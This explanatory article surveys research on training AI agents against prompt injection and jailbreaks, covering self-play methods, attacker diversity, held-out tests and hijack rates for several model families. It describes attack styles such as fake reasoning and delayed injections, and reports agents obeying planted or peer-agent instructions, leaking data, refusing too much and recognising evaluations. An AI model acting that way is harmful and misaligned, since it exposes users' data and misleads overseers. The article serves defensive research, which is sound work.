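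If the agent leaked any of the user's details, the attacker received +1 and the agent −1. If the agent finished its task, it received +1 and the attacker −1. If the agent failed or ran out of steps, both received −1. The agent therefore received the same penalty for refusing to act as for leaking, which gave it a strong incentive to keep working. However, if it had no chance of finishing, leaking did not lower its reward further. A script searched the agent's output for the user's details, but such a check could miss a password that the agent had encoded or reworded.

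Before training, the attacker and the agent both succeeded too rarely to learn much from rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 attempts with larger models from the same families, kept the attempts in which the attacker or the agent achieved its goal, and trained each smaller model to imitate the successes in its own role.

The reinforcement learning that followed used GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. This algorithm has the model attempt the same task several times, 16 in this case, and compares each attempt with the others:

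$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{reward}-\text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the agent finishes the task in 12 attempts and leaks the password in the other four. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each success gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each leak about −1.73. Each leak has a larger effect than each success because leaks are rarer. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, none is better or worse than average, and Wang and colleagues discard the group, so attacks that always fail or always work don't contribute to training.

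The most distinctive feature of ARLAS is that the agent trains against earlier versions of the attacker as well as the newest. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the attacker after each stage of training and drew the agent's opponent at random from all the copies. An agent that faces only the newest attacker may learn to resist its current trick and forget how to resist an older one. The attacker can then return to the older trick, and the two models can keep repeating this cycle without either getting better overall. The attacker always trained against the newest agent, since it would learn little from beating an outdated one.

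On new BrowserGym tasks, later versions of the agent leaked less often than earlier ones against the same attacker. Later attackers also did better against the same agent. When the agent and attacker came from the same stage of training, attacks succeeded more often as training went on, which suggests that the attacker was improving faster than the agent. The final agent still leaked less than agents trained by the other methods in the comparison, whichever attacker it faced.

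Wang and colleagues then ran the agents on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with unfamiliar tasks and attacks. The attack success rate there was the share of attempts in which the injection worked. The results for Gemma 3 were:

| Training method | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS with only the newest attacker as opponent | 6.6% | 23.5% |
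| Frozen attacker that revises its injections | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| SPAG, a self-play method adapted from word games | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Task rewards only, no attacker | 8.0% | 21.4% |

The reduction from 6.3% to 5.4% is modest. For Qwen3, attack success started at only 1.6%, which left little room for improvement, and fell to 1.4%. Repeated runs gave very similar results, so the differences are probably real, but they are much too small to make an unsafe agent safe.

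Wang and colleagues conclude that training against the whole population of attackers is critical. Their conclusion fits the results for ARLAS without a population, where the agent faced only the newest attacker and was no safer than the original model. But SPAG weakens the conclusion, because it also pairs the agent with the newest attacker and still matched ARLAS on AgentDojo. SPAG uses a different form of reinforcement learning, which may prevent forgetting in some other way. Training against older attackers is therefore useful, but perhaps not essential.

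### What can go wrong when both sides learn

Joint training can break down if one side wins too easily. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft studied this problem in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). They worked with jailbreaks, so their results apply to prompt injection only by analogy. The defender was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and the attacker had either 7 or 14 billion. The two models took turns training, each for ten steps while the other was frozen.

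A jailbreak contains no legitimate task for the defender to complete, so Bullwinkel and colleagues had to reward usefulness separately, by mixing harmless requests into the training. On attacks, the defender's reward fell as it gave more harmful help, while on harmless requests it earned more for relevant and detailed answers. A defender that refused everything would score perfectly on the attacks but very badly on the harmless requests.

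Earlier researchers had found GRPO unstable when the attacker and defender both learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no such instability in any version of their method, and the defender stayed helpful throughout. But training worked less well when the attacker had no earlier training in writing attacks. Deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one, so the defender won nearly every round. Its rewards then hardly varied, which gave GRPO little training signal.

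The attacker therefore trained alone before the defender began learning. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts, attacks succeeded against the resulting defenders 22% of the time on average, compared with 32% for defenders trained without this head start and 86% for the original model. Results without the head start varied widely across only three runs, so the benefit of the head start could be much smaller or larger than ten percentage points.

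A stronger attacker also produced a safer defender. In single runs, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 32% of the time after training with the 7-billion-parameter attacker and 21% after training with the larger one. But the defender also answered fewer of the harmless requests that look harmful, 89% instead of 96%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from over-refusal, even though the reward was designed to prevent it.

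The hardest problem to fix was mode collapse, in which the attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests. This left the defender weak against other styles of jailbreak. In one collection of these, 24% still succeeded against the best defender, compared with 39% against the original model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques for keeping an attacker's wording varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the attacker's main strategy unchanged. Varied wording is a poor measure of varied attacks because an attacker can phrase the same strategy in many ways.

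They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against a diverse pool of defenders. OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red supports using many defenders, at least for a much larger model with far more computing power. Nobody has shown that using many defenders would be enough for the small models in the Microsoft experiments.

### How Anthropic and Google train their models

Anthropic and Google have published less about their methods than OpenAI. In a November 2025 post on browser use, Anthropic says it trains its model Claude with reinforcement learning on injections embedded in simulated web pages. Claude earns a reward when it recognises the malicious instructions and refuses to follow them, even if they look authoritative or urgent. Anthropic does not say whether the reward also depends on finishing the user's task. If it doesn't, Claude could learn to refuse too much unless other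 parts of its training reward it for continuing the task.

Anthropic's 2026 announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a growing library of injections from the company's automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train future models. As with the saved attackers in ARLAS, new models can be trained against attacks that earlier models have already learned to resist.

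Human testers are an important part of this approach. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human security researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red's results in 2026 weaken that claim, at least for well-defined scenarios. Anthropic has not explained how it trains its automated attackers or whether they keep learning while Claude does. Its publications therefore show that Claude undergoes adversarial training, but not whether that training includes self-play.

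*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google evaluates Gemini's resistance to instructions hidden in the data its tools retrieve. Wang and colleagues count this work among methods that generate attacks with a guided evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes injections to find more effective ones. Such methods save human effort, but people still typically design the first injections and the ways of changing them, which limits the variety of attacks.

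The ARLAS experiments give a reason to be cautious about training on such attacks. One comparison trained Gemma 3 against this kind of attacker, a frozen model that revises its injections with advice from a second model. The training made Gemma 3 safer on BrowserGym but not on AgentDojo, where the attacks were unfamiliar. Gemini is far more capable than Gemma 3 and may generalise better.

By April 2026, Google had a central catalogue of attacks, which Gavish (2026) describes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. The attacks come from human and automated red-teaming, public reports and a programme that pays outside researchers for finding weaknesses. Google's staff reproduce each attack and check for duplicates, then a tool called Simula generates variants. Google uses such synthetic data to train Gemini to ignore instructions hidden in emails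 and documents while still following the user's request.

Gavish reports that this has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at ordinary work, but gives no figures and does not say whether the training includes reinforcement learning. Training on variants of a known attack may teach a model to recognise similar attacks, whereas an attacker rewarded for success can move on to something quite different. But Google's catalogue contains attacks that outsiders invented for their own purposes, and an attacker like GPT-Red might never try some of them.

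## Whether the training carries over to new kinds of attack

A trained agent will read emails and web pages from attackers who have never seen the injections used in its training. The training helps against these attackers only if it generalises, meaning that the agent also resists attacks unlike those it was trained on. Researchers measure this with held-out tests, which use attacks, tasks or whole domains kept out of the training data. An agent can do well on one such test and badly on another, because a new attack may use new wording, a new trick or an old trick in a new place.

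### Mode collapse

Mode collapse happens because an attacker model normally earns the same reward for repeating a successful attack as for inventing a new one. Bullwinkel and colleagues could not fix this problem in their jailbreak experiments.

GRPO, the algorithm used to train ARLAS, can lead an attacker to rely on a single trick. Suppose an attacker writes 16 injections for the tax case. Four use the same trick and succeed, while the other 12 try different approaches and fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successful trick more likely and the other approaches less likely, including any that would have worked after some revision. Later groups therefore contain more copies of the trick. When all 16 injections use it and succeed, every advantage is zero, and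 the reward no longer encourages other approaches. Self-play can change this if the defender learns to resist the trick, which a frozen defender cannot do.

The agent then learns from what the attacker collected. If 5,000 emails all claim that the user has already approved sending the tax documents, the agent can resist every one of them by learning to distrust claims of approval. That lesson may not help if the next attacker seeks the same documents by posing as a tax office with an urgent deadline.

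Rewarding an attacker for varied wording does not reliably produce new kinds of attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, met its variety target by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measures the variety of an attacker's injections by technique rather than by wording. It lists 34 techniques for constructing an injection and defines coverage as the share of them that produced at least one working injection. The attacker, AutoPI, is a prompted language model with no additional training. Damianakis and Psounis ran it in two ways against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on the AgentDojo benchmark, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. When AutoPI refined an injection already known to be strong, it succeeded in 67% of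 the scenarios, using 20 techniques. When it worked through all 34 techniques, it succeeded in 43%, using 31. An attacker with a higher success rate can therefore produce a narrower set of training examples. Damianakis and Psounis did not train an agent on either set, so their experiment does not show which would have given the better defence.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. As Zorz describes it, they ran both against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282.

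The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on each collection separately, and tested the two agents with three attacks that neither had seen. The most successful attack on the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the most successful attack on the agent trained on RL-Hammer's collection. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

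PISmith's collection also came from more tasks, about 385 compared with about 187 for RL-Hammer, so the agent practised resisting attacks in more situations, but it still did worse. The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to mode collapse, and by their own measure both collections stopped gaining much variety early in the tools' training. That would explain why thousands of extra injections added little protection, but it does not fully explain why the agent trained on more of them did worse. Possibly each tool settled on a few tricks, and RL-Hammer's happened to prepare the agent better for the three test attacks.

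The sample is only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The failure rate of 19 out of 40 therefore applies to known weak spots and is a poor guide to ordinary use. If the two results came from independent samples, a gap of eight tasks would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The count of three setups out of four is not much stronger evidence, since four tosses of a fair coin give at least three heads 31% of the time. The study gives good reason to doubt that training an agent on a larger number of successful attacks makes it safer, but it is only weak evidence that doing so causes harm.

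### Training on two templates

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, an earlier paper from the same three universities, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a collection of fixed, hand-written attacks with injections that RL-Hammer had found against Qwen3-4B. The added injections clustered around two templates. After supervised fine-tuning on the combined collection, the model was more resistant to the attacks in it, but the success rate of InjecAgent, a family of attacks not in the collection, rose from 25.7% to 30.7% of test cases.

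Damianakis and Psounis cite these two figures as evidence that narrow attacks leave gaps in a defence, but the full results are more mixed. The increase is about 21 of 420 test cases on one small model. He et al. also compare the model before and after all of this training, so the increase cannot be attributed to RL-Hammer's injections alone.

Other results improved. Across five families of hand-written attacks kept out of the collection, including InjecAgent, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. That average overstates how well the training carried over, because two of the five families were the templates on which RL-Hammer had converged. An adaptive attack called Genetic Search, which evolves its injections against the model, broke 23 of 40 vulnerable tasks before the training and 16 after it. Narrow training thus gave some protection against new attacks, but the protection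 was patchy and the model became considerably less useful, completing 49.5% of ordinary tasks instead of 61.9%.

### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues propose a remedy, RETA, that pays the attacker for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. A language model reads each injection and writes a short description of the strategy behind it. The program compares this description with a dictionary of known strategies, which it has built from earlier successful attacks. A judge model then gives a score s from 1 to 5 for how completely the dictionary explains the new injection. The variety reward is

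$$r_{\text{div}} = 1-\frac{s-1}{4}$$

The variety reward is 0 for an injection that the dictionary explains completely (a score of 5) and 1 for one that it hardly explains (a score of 1). Every 50 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary to include the successful injections that scored 1 or 2. A strategy that was new in one period therefore earns little variety reward if the attacker repeats it in the next. Changing capital letters should earn none, if the two language models describe and judge the strategies correctly.

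To test whether the variety reward helps, He and colleagues divided an attacker's training into phases and trained a fresh defender on the injections from each phase. They tested these defenders against ChatInject, a family of attacks kept out of training. ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% for the first phase to 25% for the last without the variety reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trend favours the reward, but the run with it started at a much higher success rate and ended only five percentage points below the run without it.

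RETA also trains the defender to reason, before each action, about whether the action follows from the user's request. In the tax case, a request to summarise the mail gives no reason to forward documents, however the attacker words the email. He and colleagues tested this reasoning on its own by adding it to their supervised fine-tuning. Average attack success across the five unseen families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and Genetic Search broke 11 of 40 tasks instead of 16. Whether training carries over therefore depends both on how varied the attacks are and on whether the agent learns to check its actions against the user's request or to recognise suspicious text.

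Genetic Search broke 20 of the 40 tasks when the defender trained with reinforcement learning on hand-written attacks alone, 7 when it trained on injections from the attacker with the variety reward, and 3 with the complete method. Averaged over six adaptive attacks, the attack success rate against Qwen3-4B fell from 32.1% without a defence to 2.9% with RETA, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only slightly, from 61.9% to 60.8%.

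He et al. also read some of the remaining failures. In some, the model stated that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. The reward depended on the outcome of the whole attempt, not on whether each action matched the reasoning before it. In other failures, the model treated all outside data as unsafe and abandoned a task that needed it.

PIPETTE, the remedy in the November study, follows a similar plan. Zorz explains that it sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a working injection that uses a new one. The agent then learns to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against both of the small models in that test. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded more often, on up to four of the 40 tasks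 (10%) across the three models tested this way.

The PIPETTE agent based on Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original model. If the researchers used the same 97 tasks as He and colleagues, that is 63 tasks against 60, a difference too small to show an improvement, though it suggests the training did no harm. The security gains are much too large to dismiss in the same way, but they come from small models and a small set of tasks. The two papers share methods and institutions, so they do not independently confirm each other.

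### Training against many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red learns varied attacks by facing many defenders. Suppose, for example, that an attacker meets three defenders equally often, and each has a different weakness. A trick that always works on one and never on the others succeeds a third of the time. An attacker that works out which defender it faces and chooses the matching trick succeeds every time. The reward for success therefore favours learning all three tricks, and nobody has to define or measure variety.

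In the same case, once the attacker can beat all three defenders, it gains nothing by looking for a fourth trick. This limits the approach, so the pool of defenders has to contain many different weaknesses, or keep changing, as GPT-Red's did during self-play.

Wallace and colleagues read GPT-Red's attacks and judged them highly diverse, even for the same goal in the same environment. They also found that GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or general guidance about which strategy to use, so OpenAI's staff can direct it towards neglected strategies. But they don't report how many techniques it covers, so we can't tell whether a pool of defenders produces more variety than the explicit rewards in RETA and PIPETTE.

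### GPT-5.6 on held-out tests

The best evidence from a large laboratory that the training carries over comes from GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues trained it on GPT-Red's indirect injections, they held back the stronger half of the attacks. They also held back one dataset, with its own tasks and scenarios, from each broad domain, such as web search or calling a developer's functions. The whole domain of agentic coding, in which an agent works on software with powerful tools, was held back too.

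GPT-5.6's resistance rose during training, and by the end it resisted more than half of the attacks in every one of these tests and 89% in the best. This rise is more informative than a comparison with an older model because it follows one model through one training run. The run improved GPT-5.6's resistance to injections it had never seen, though some of the improvement may have come from the ordinary tasks in the run.

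A result just over 50% means that nearly half the attacks in that test succeeded or were scored as successes. Wallace and colleagues warn that wrong labels, ambiguous cases and errors in the reward keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests. They also chose some of the attacks for their strength, so the figure does not estimate how often GPT-5.6 would fail in ordinary use. It does show that learning to resist weaker attacks gives only partial protection against stronger ones or in unfamiliar settings.

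GPT-5.6 did better against injections written by people. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the public competition on it, and the only success the automatic grader recorded was a scoring error. People outside OpenAI wrote these attacks, so they are a useful check on a model trained against GPT-Red. But the contestants wrote them for earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

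The largest improvement was in direct injection. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This is little evidence of resistance to unfamiliar techniques, because the attacks came from an attacker model that specialised in this technique, and GPT-Red also used it heavily. Five of the six direct-injection tests used attacks from OpenAI's automated attackers. The sixth, Tensor Trust, used attacks from an online game in which people tried to get past each other's defences.

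### Which kinds of novelty the tests cover

Each of OpenAI's tests for indirect injection changes something and leaves something else familiar:

| Held-out material | What is new to GPT-5.6 | What may be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks | More effective injections | The attacker and its techniques |
| One dataset from each domain | Tasks and scenarios | The type of work, the attacker and its techniques |
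| Agentic coding | A whole domain of attacks | The attacker and its techniques |
| Human competition entries | The authors of the attacks | Techniques that GPT-Red also discovered |

The first test divides the attacks by success rate, so a strong injection in the test may use the same technique as a weak one in training. In the coding test, GPT-5.6 had to resist injections in a domain where it had not practised against them, although it had presumably learned to write code in the rest of its training. GPT-Red, however, had trained on attacking coding agents.

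None of these tests removes a technique from training altogether and then measures resistance to it. Such a test would need a list of techniques, a reliable way to label each injection and a second model trained without the chosen technique. He and colleagues come closer by testing on separate families of attacks, but RL-Hammer converged on two of their held-out templates, which shows how easily an attacker can rediscover what the researchers meant to leave out.

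Damianakis and Psounis express the resulting problem as an inequality. Let C be all classes of technique, S the classes that a test includes, and R_c the share of scenarios in which the agent holds out against the best attacker limited to class c. Then

$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C} R_c$$

If a test omits the class of attack that an agent resists least, the lowest result in the test will overstate the agent's worst-case robustness. Figures from Google DeepMind illustrate this. With 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one technique, which disguises the structure of the conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker was also free to use that technique, but its search did not exploit it fully. Adaptive testing alone therefore doesn't ensure that a test covers every important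 technique.

How well training protects against an injection can also depend more on where the injection arrives than on its technique. Damianakis and Psounis report an example that Anthropic documented while developing Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted into the chat. The Model Spec describes such a case, in which a user pastes an article without noticing the request at its end. The early versions had apparently learned to treat instructions differently depending on their source. OpenAI's tests for indirect injection would not reveal this problem, because they put the attack in tool results or files.

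In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Nassi, 2026), resistance to immediate injections did not fully carry over to delayed ones, which do nothing when the agent first reads them and take effect only when a later condition is met. One model, trained through preference optimisation to favour the better of two responses, resisted every ordinary injection in the comparison but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones, always at the moment the condition was met. Across a group of frontier models, delayed injections succeeded 16.5% of the time on average, compared with 2.4% for immediate commands with the same goals.

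Nassi's trained model did not learn through self-play, and the result does not show how GPT-5.6 would respond. But the standard tests would probably miss the weakness. Nassi and colleagues note that their own evaluation, like current benchmarks for agents, places an injection in a single session and judges the attempt when that session ends, which leaves out attacks that persist in an agent's memory, develop over several exchanges or affect a later session. GPT-Red has a similar gap, because it attacks at a single point and has limited practice in long exchanges. These agents have therefore had little practice against attacks such as an instruction planted in parts a week apart, and researchers have done little testing of them.

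## How often trained agents are still hijacked

Sol, the flagship model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, failed on 0.05% of the attacks in one 2026 test, but attackers hijacked it in 27% of the scenarios in another. The results can both be right because the tests used different attacks, delivered them in different ways and counted successes differently. A failure rate therefore means little without the details of the test.

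### What the percentages count

Most of OpenAI's recent figures are rates per attempt. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company divides successful attacks by the total number of times GPT-Red queried the defender. GPT-Red develops an injection by trying out drafts, so many of these queries probably tested early drafts that had little chance of working.

An attacker can break many scenarios even when only a small share of its attempts succeed. Suppose GPT-Red queries an agent 50 times in each of 100 scenarios, and exactly one query works in each. The success rate per attempt is 100 out of 5,000, or 2%, although GPT-Red has broken all 100 scenarios. The rate would also be 2% if every query worked in two scenarios and none worked in the other 98.

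OpenAI applies a stricter measure to jailbreaks. In the multi-turn jailbreak test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. This is more informative about how a model would fare against an attacker who keeps trying.

Results also depend on whether the attacks are fixed. One of OpenAI's older tests placed known injections in the output of connectors, which link a model to services such as Gmail. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1% and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. On a stronger set of attacks, aimed at web search and function calling, the score rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September 2026 OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

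Fixed attacks can also make an older model look worse than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of one set of jailbreak prompts about biology, compared with 97.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Attacker models had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score low and warns that their scores do not represent ordinary use. The same caution applies to any set of injections that testers selected for having worked on an earlier model.

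Finally, a test may cover the model alone or the whole product. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against models without system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model, such as monitors. They note that a real attacker would therefore succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections in environments kept out of training. This is a very low rate against an attacker that beat nearly every earlier model it faced. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on injections from GPT-Red, so the attacker's methods were not new to it.

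The 0.05% average also includes many weak attacks. On the separate collection of attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, GPT-5.6 failed 4.1% of the time, about 80 times the average rate. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injection, Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the 0.05% might suggest.

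Indirect injections worked more often. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in a copy of the scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red could query the model and revise each injection, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

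For Sol, the indirect rate is about 75 times the direct one, but the two tests use different tasks, so the ratio is not precise. A plausible reason for the gap is that the model in a direct test has to follow an explicit rule from a higher-ranking message, while an agent that reads email has to use what the emails contain and decide which parts it should not act on.

More surprisingly, the flagship, Sol, had the highest hijacking rate of the three. Terra also beat Sol on the older test for search and function calling, scoring 94.6% against 91.0%. The differences are small and could partly be chance, but they don't support the idea that a more capable model is automatically harder to hijack. An attack on a less capable agent may sometimes fail because the agent can't carry out the attacker's task.

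GPT-5.6 resisted all the recorded human attacks from the same competition, after Wallace and colleagues corrected the one grading error. However, these attacks were written in 2025 for other models and were not adapted to GPT-5.6.

### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI continued to train its models on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-5.6. The table shows the share of GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded against each model. The figures for Astra come from its system card. Those for GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from a Chinese news article by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, which reports on OpenAI's card of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

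| Model | Direct injections that succeeded | Indirect injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Astra's improvement on indirect injections is the largest in the table. The attack success rate fell eighteenfold within two months, from about one attempt in 27 to one in 480. Direct injections left little room for improvement, and OpenAI describes that test as saturated too.

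The cheaper models did not improve nearly as much. GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate is about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Luna's is higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's 2.94%, even though a section added to the Astra card on 22 September reports that both new models improved substantially on their predecessors. Either Luna became less resistant between September and October, or the test became harder. Comparing system cards cannot show which, because OpenAI revises its tests, its graders and sometimes the models themselves between cards.

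On this test, GPT-Red's attempts succeeded 20 times as often against Luna as against Astra. According to 鲍, ChatGPT's free version uses GPT-6 Luna and most paid plans use GPT-6 Sol, so a headline figure for OpenAI's most robust model doesn't apply to the agents many users have.

The probability that a user will suffer an attack depends on how many injections the agent meets. None of these percentages is that probability, as TechRepublic also stresses. If an agent read 10,000 emails in a year and one in 1,000 contained an injection as effective as GPT-Red's average attempt, it would meet ten injections. On average, 0.42 of them would succeed against GPT-6 Luna and 0.02 against Astra. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real frequency of injections. Attackers may choose their targets, so an executive's inbox could contain far more injections than a student's.

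In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights OpenAI's statement that resistance to jailbreaks had regressed. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz thinks partly mitigated the problem. The regression shows that robustness can decline from one release to the next, so results for one model cannot be assumed to hold for its successor. A jailbreak is a different attack from an injection, however, so the new models are not necessarily easier to hijack.

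The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. In injection tests, an agent might be more careful in an obviously artificial mailbox than in a real one. There is no direct evidence that this has lowered the measured rates, but the possibility is a reason to prefer tests that closely resemble real work.

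### Attacks from outside OpenAI

The 2025 competition is useful because its attacks came from many people with no stake in OpenAI's training method, and because all 13 models faced the same scenarios. In most scenarios, contestants also had to hide the attack from the user.

Concealment makes an attack more dangerous, since a user who notices a problem may still be able to change a password or stop a payment. But because the rule requires concealment, the competition's success rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. In the tax case, an agent that forwarded the documents and then told the user would count as having resisted, although the attacker would already have them.

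GPT-5.6 did much worse against newer attacks of this kind than against the recorded ones from 2025. Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 selected attacks from the first-quarter and April 2026 rounds of its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena. The attacks targeted agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer, and aimed to steal or destroy data, take over a system or make unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports that the estimated probability of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

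Several differences could explain why GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded attack from 2025 but did much worse against Gray Swan's. The 2025 collection covered only function calling, while Gray Swan's also included coding and computer use. The newer measure gives the attacker 15 chances. Gray Swan had also selected its attacks, perhaps partly for their strength.

Astra's improvement is also smaller on this test, about threefold compared with eighteenfold against GPT-Red. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts works. A model can therefore become much more resistant to each attempt and still lose a fair number of scenarios. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, so it had more practice with that attacker's methods than with those of Gray Swan's contestants.

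Even the threefold improvement may not come entirely from training. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, and OpenAI does not state whether GPT-5.6 Sol had equivalent protection. The 8.5% figure also comes from fixed attacks collected before OpenAI released either model. An attacker who could study Astra's responses and revise the injections would probably succeed more often.

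This is the best outside evidence on the GPT-6 generation, but it is only partly independent. Gray Swan supplied the attacks and made the evaluation with OpenAI, which published the result in its system card.

### Instructions from other agents

OpenAI also ran a test that closely resembles indirect injection, though it classes the test as one of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach a simulated message board, where messages that appear to be from other agents encourage it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve unauthorised access. The user has not asked the agent to communicate with anyone.

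GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the improper instructions in 52%. OpenAI designed the scenario to draw out this behaviour and revised it repeatedly, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. But the attack reached the agent as third-party text, and the training against GPT-Red gave little protection against it.

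GPT-5.6 may have learned to distrust text that claimed to come from a higher authority, but not to recognise a message from an apparent colleague as a possible attack. The agent may instead have been stuck on its task and looking for any way to continue. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

The later models did much better. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of samples and never followed the improper instructions. GPT-6 Sol engaged about as often but followed them in 11%. GPT-6 Luna never communicated or followed the instructions, but it also found the board less often than the others. Luna was the weakest of the three in GPT-Red's test, so a single score cannot rank these models for every kind of hostile text.

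An agent can also cause the same harm without an attacker. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, where every task could still be done safely. With no added policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked data in 14.1% of cases and Astra in 4.3%. Both rates are well above the models' failure rates against GPT-Red's indirect injections. The scenarios were deliberately difficult and the tests are not directly comparable, but the hijack rate is only part of the risk to a user's tax documents.

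### Claude and Gemini

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a predecessor of Claude Opus 5.5, attack success rates varied widely between settings. An automated attacker called Shade never succeeded against a coding agent, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. Against an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, Shade succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

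The type of agent therefore mattered most in these tests. An agent that operates a screen has to interpret images and page layouts, and it sees text from many sources at once, which may make attacks easier to hide. OpenAI tested GPT-Red's indirect injections in scenarios where the agent calls functions and mostly reads text, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same models would resist injections when operating a computer.

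In the Google DeepMind tests that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a general attacker with 150 attempts per scenario hijacked Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, and a specialised one did so in 64%. Astra's lower figure of 8.5% is not evidence that it is several times as secure as Gemini or Claude, because Astra faced fixed attacks and only 15 attempts. The Claude and Gemini tests used different scenarios and safeguards, and their attackers had many more attempts.

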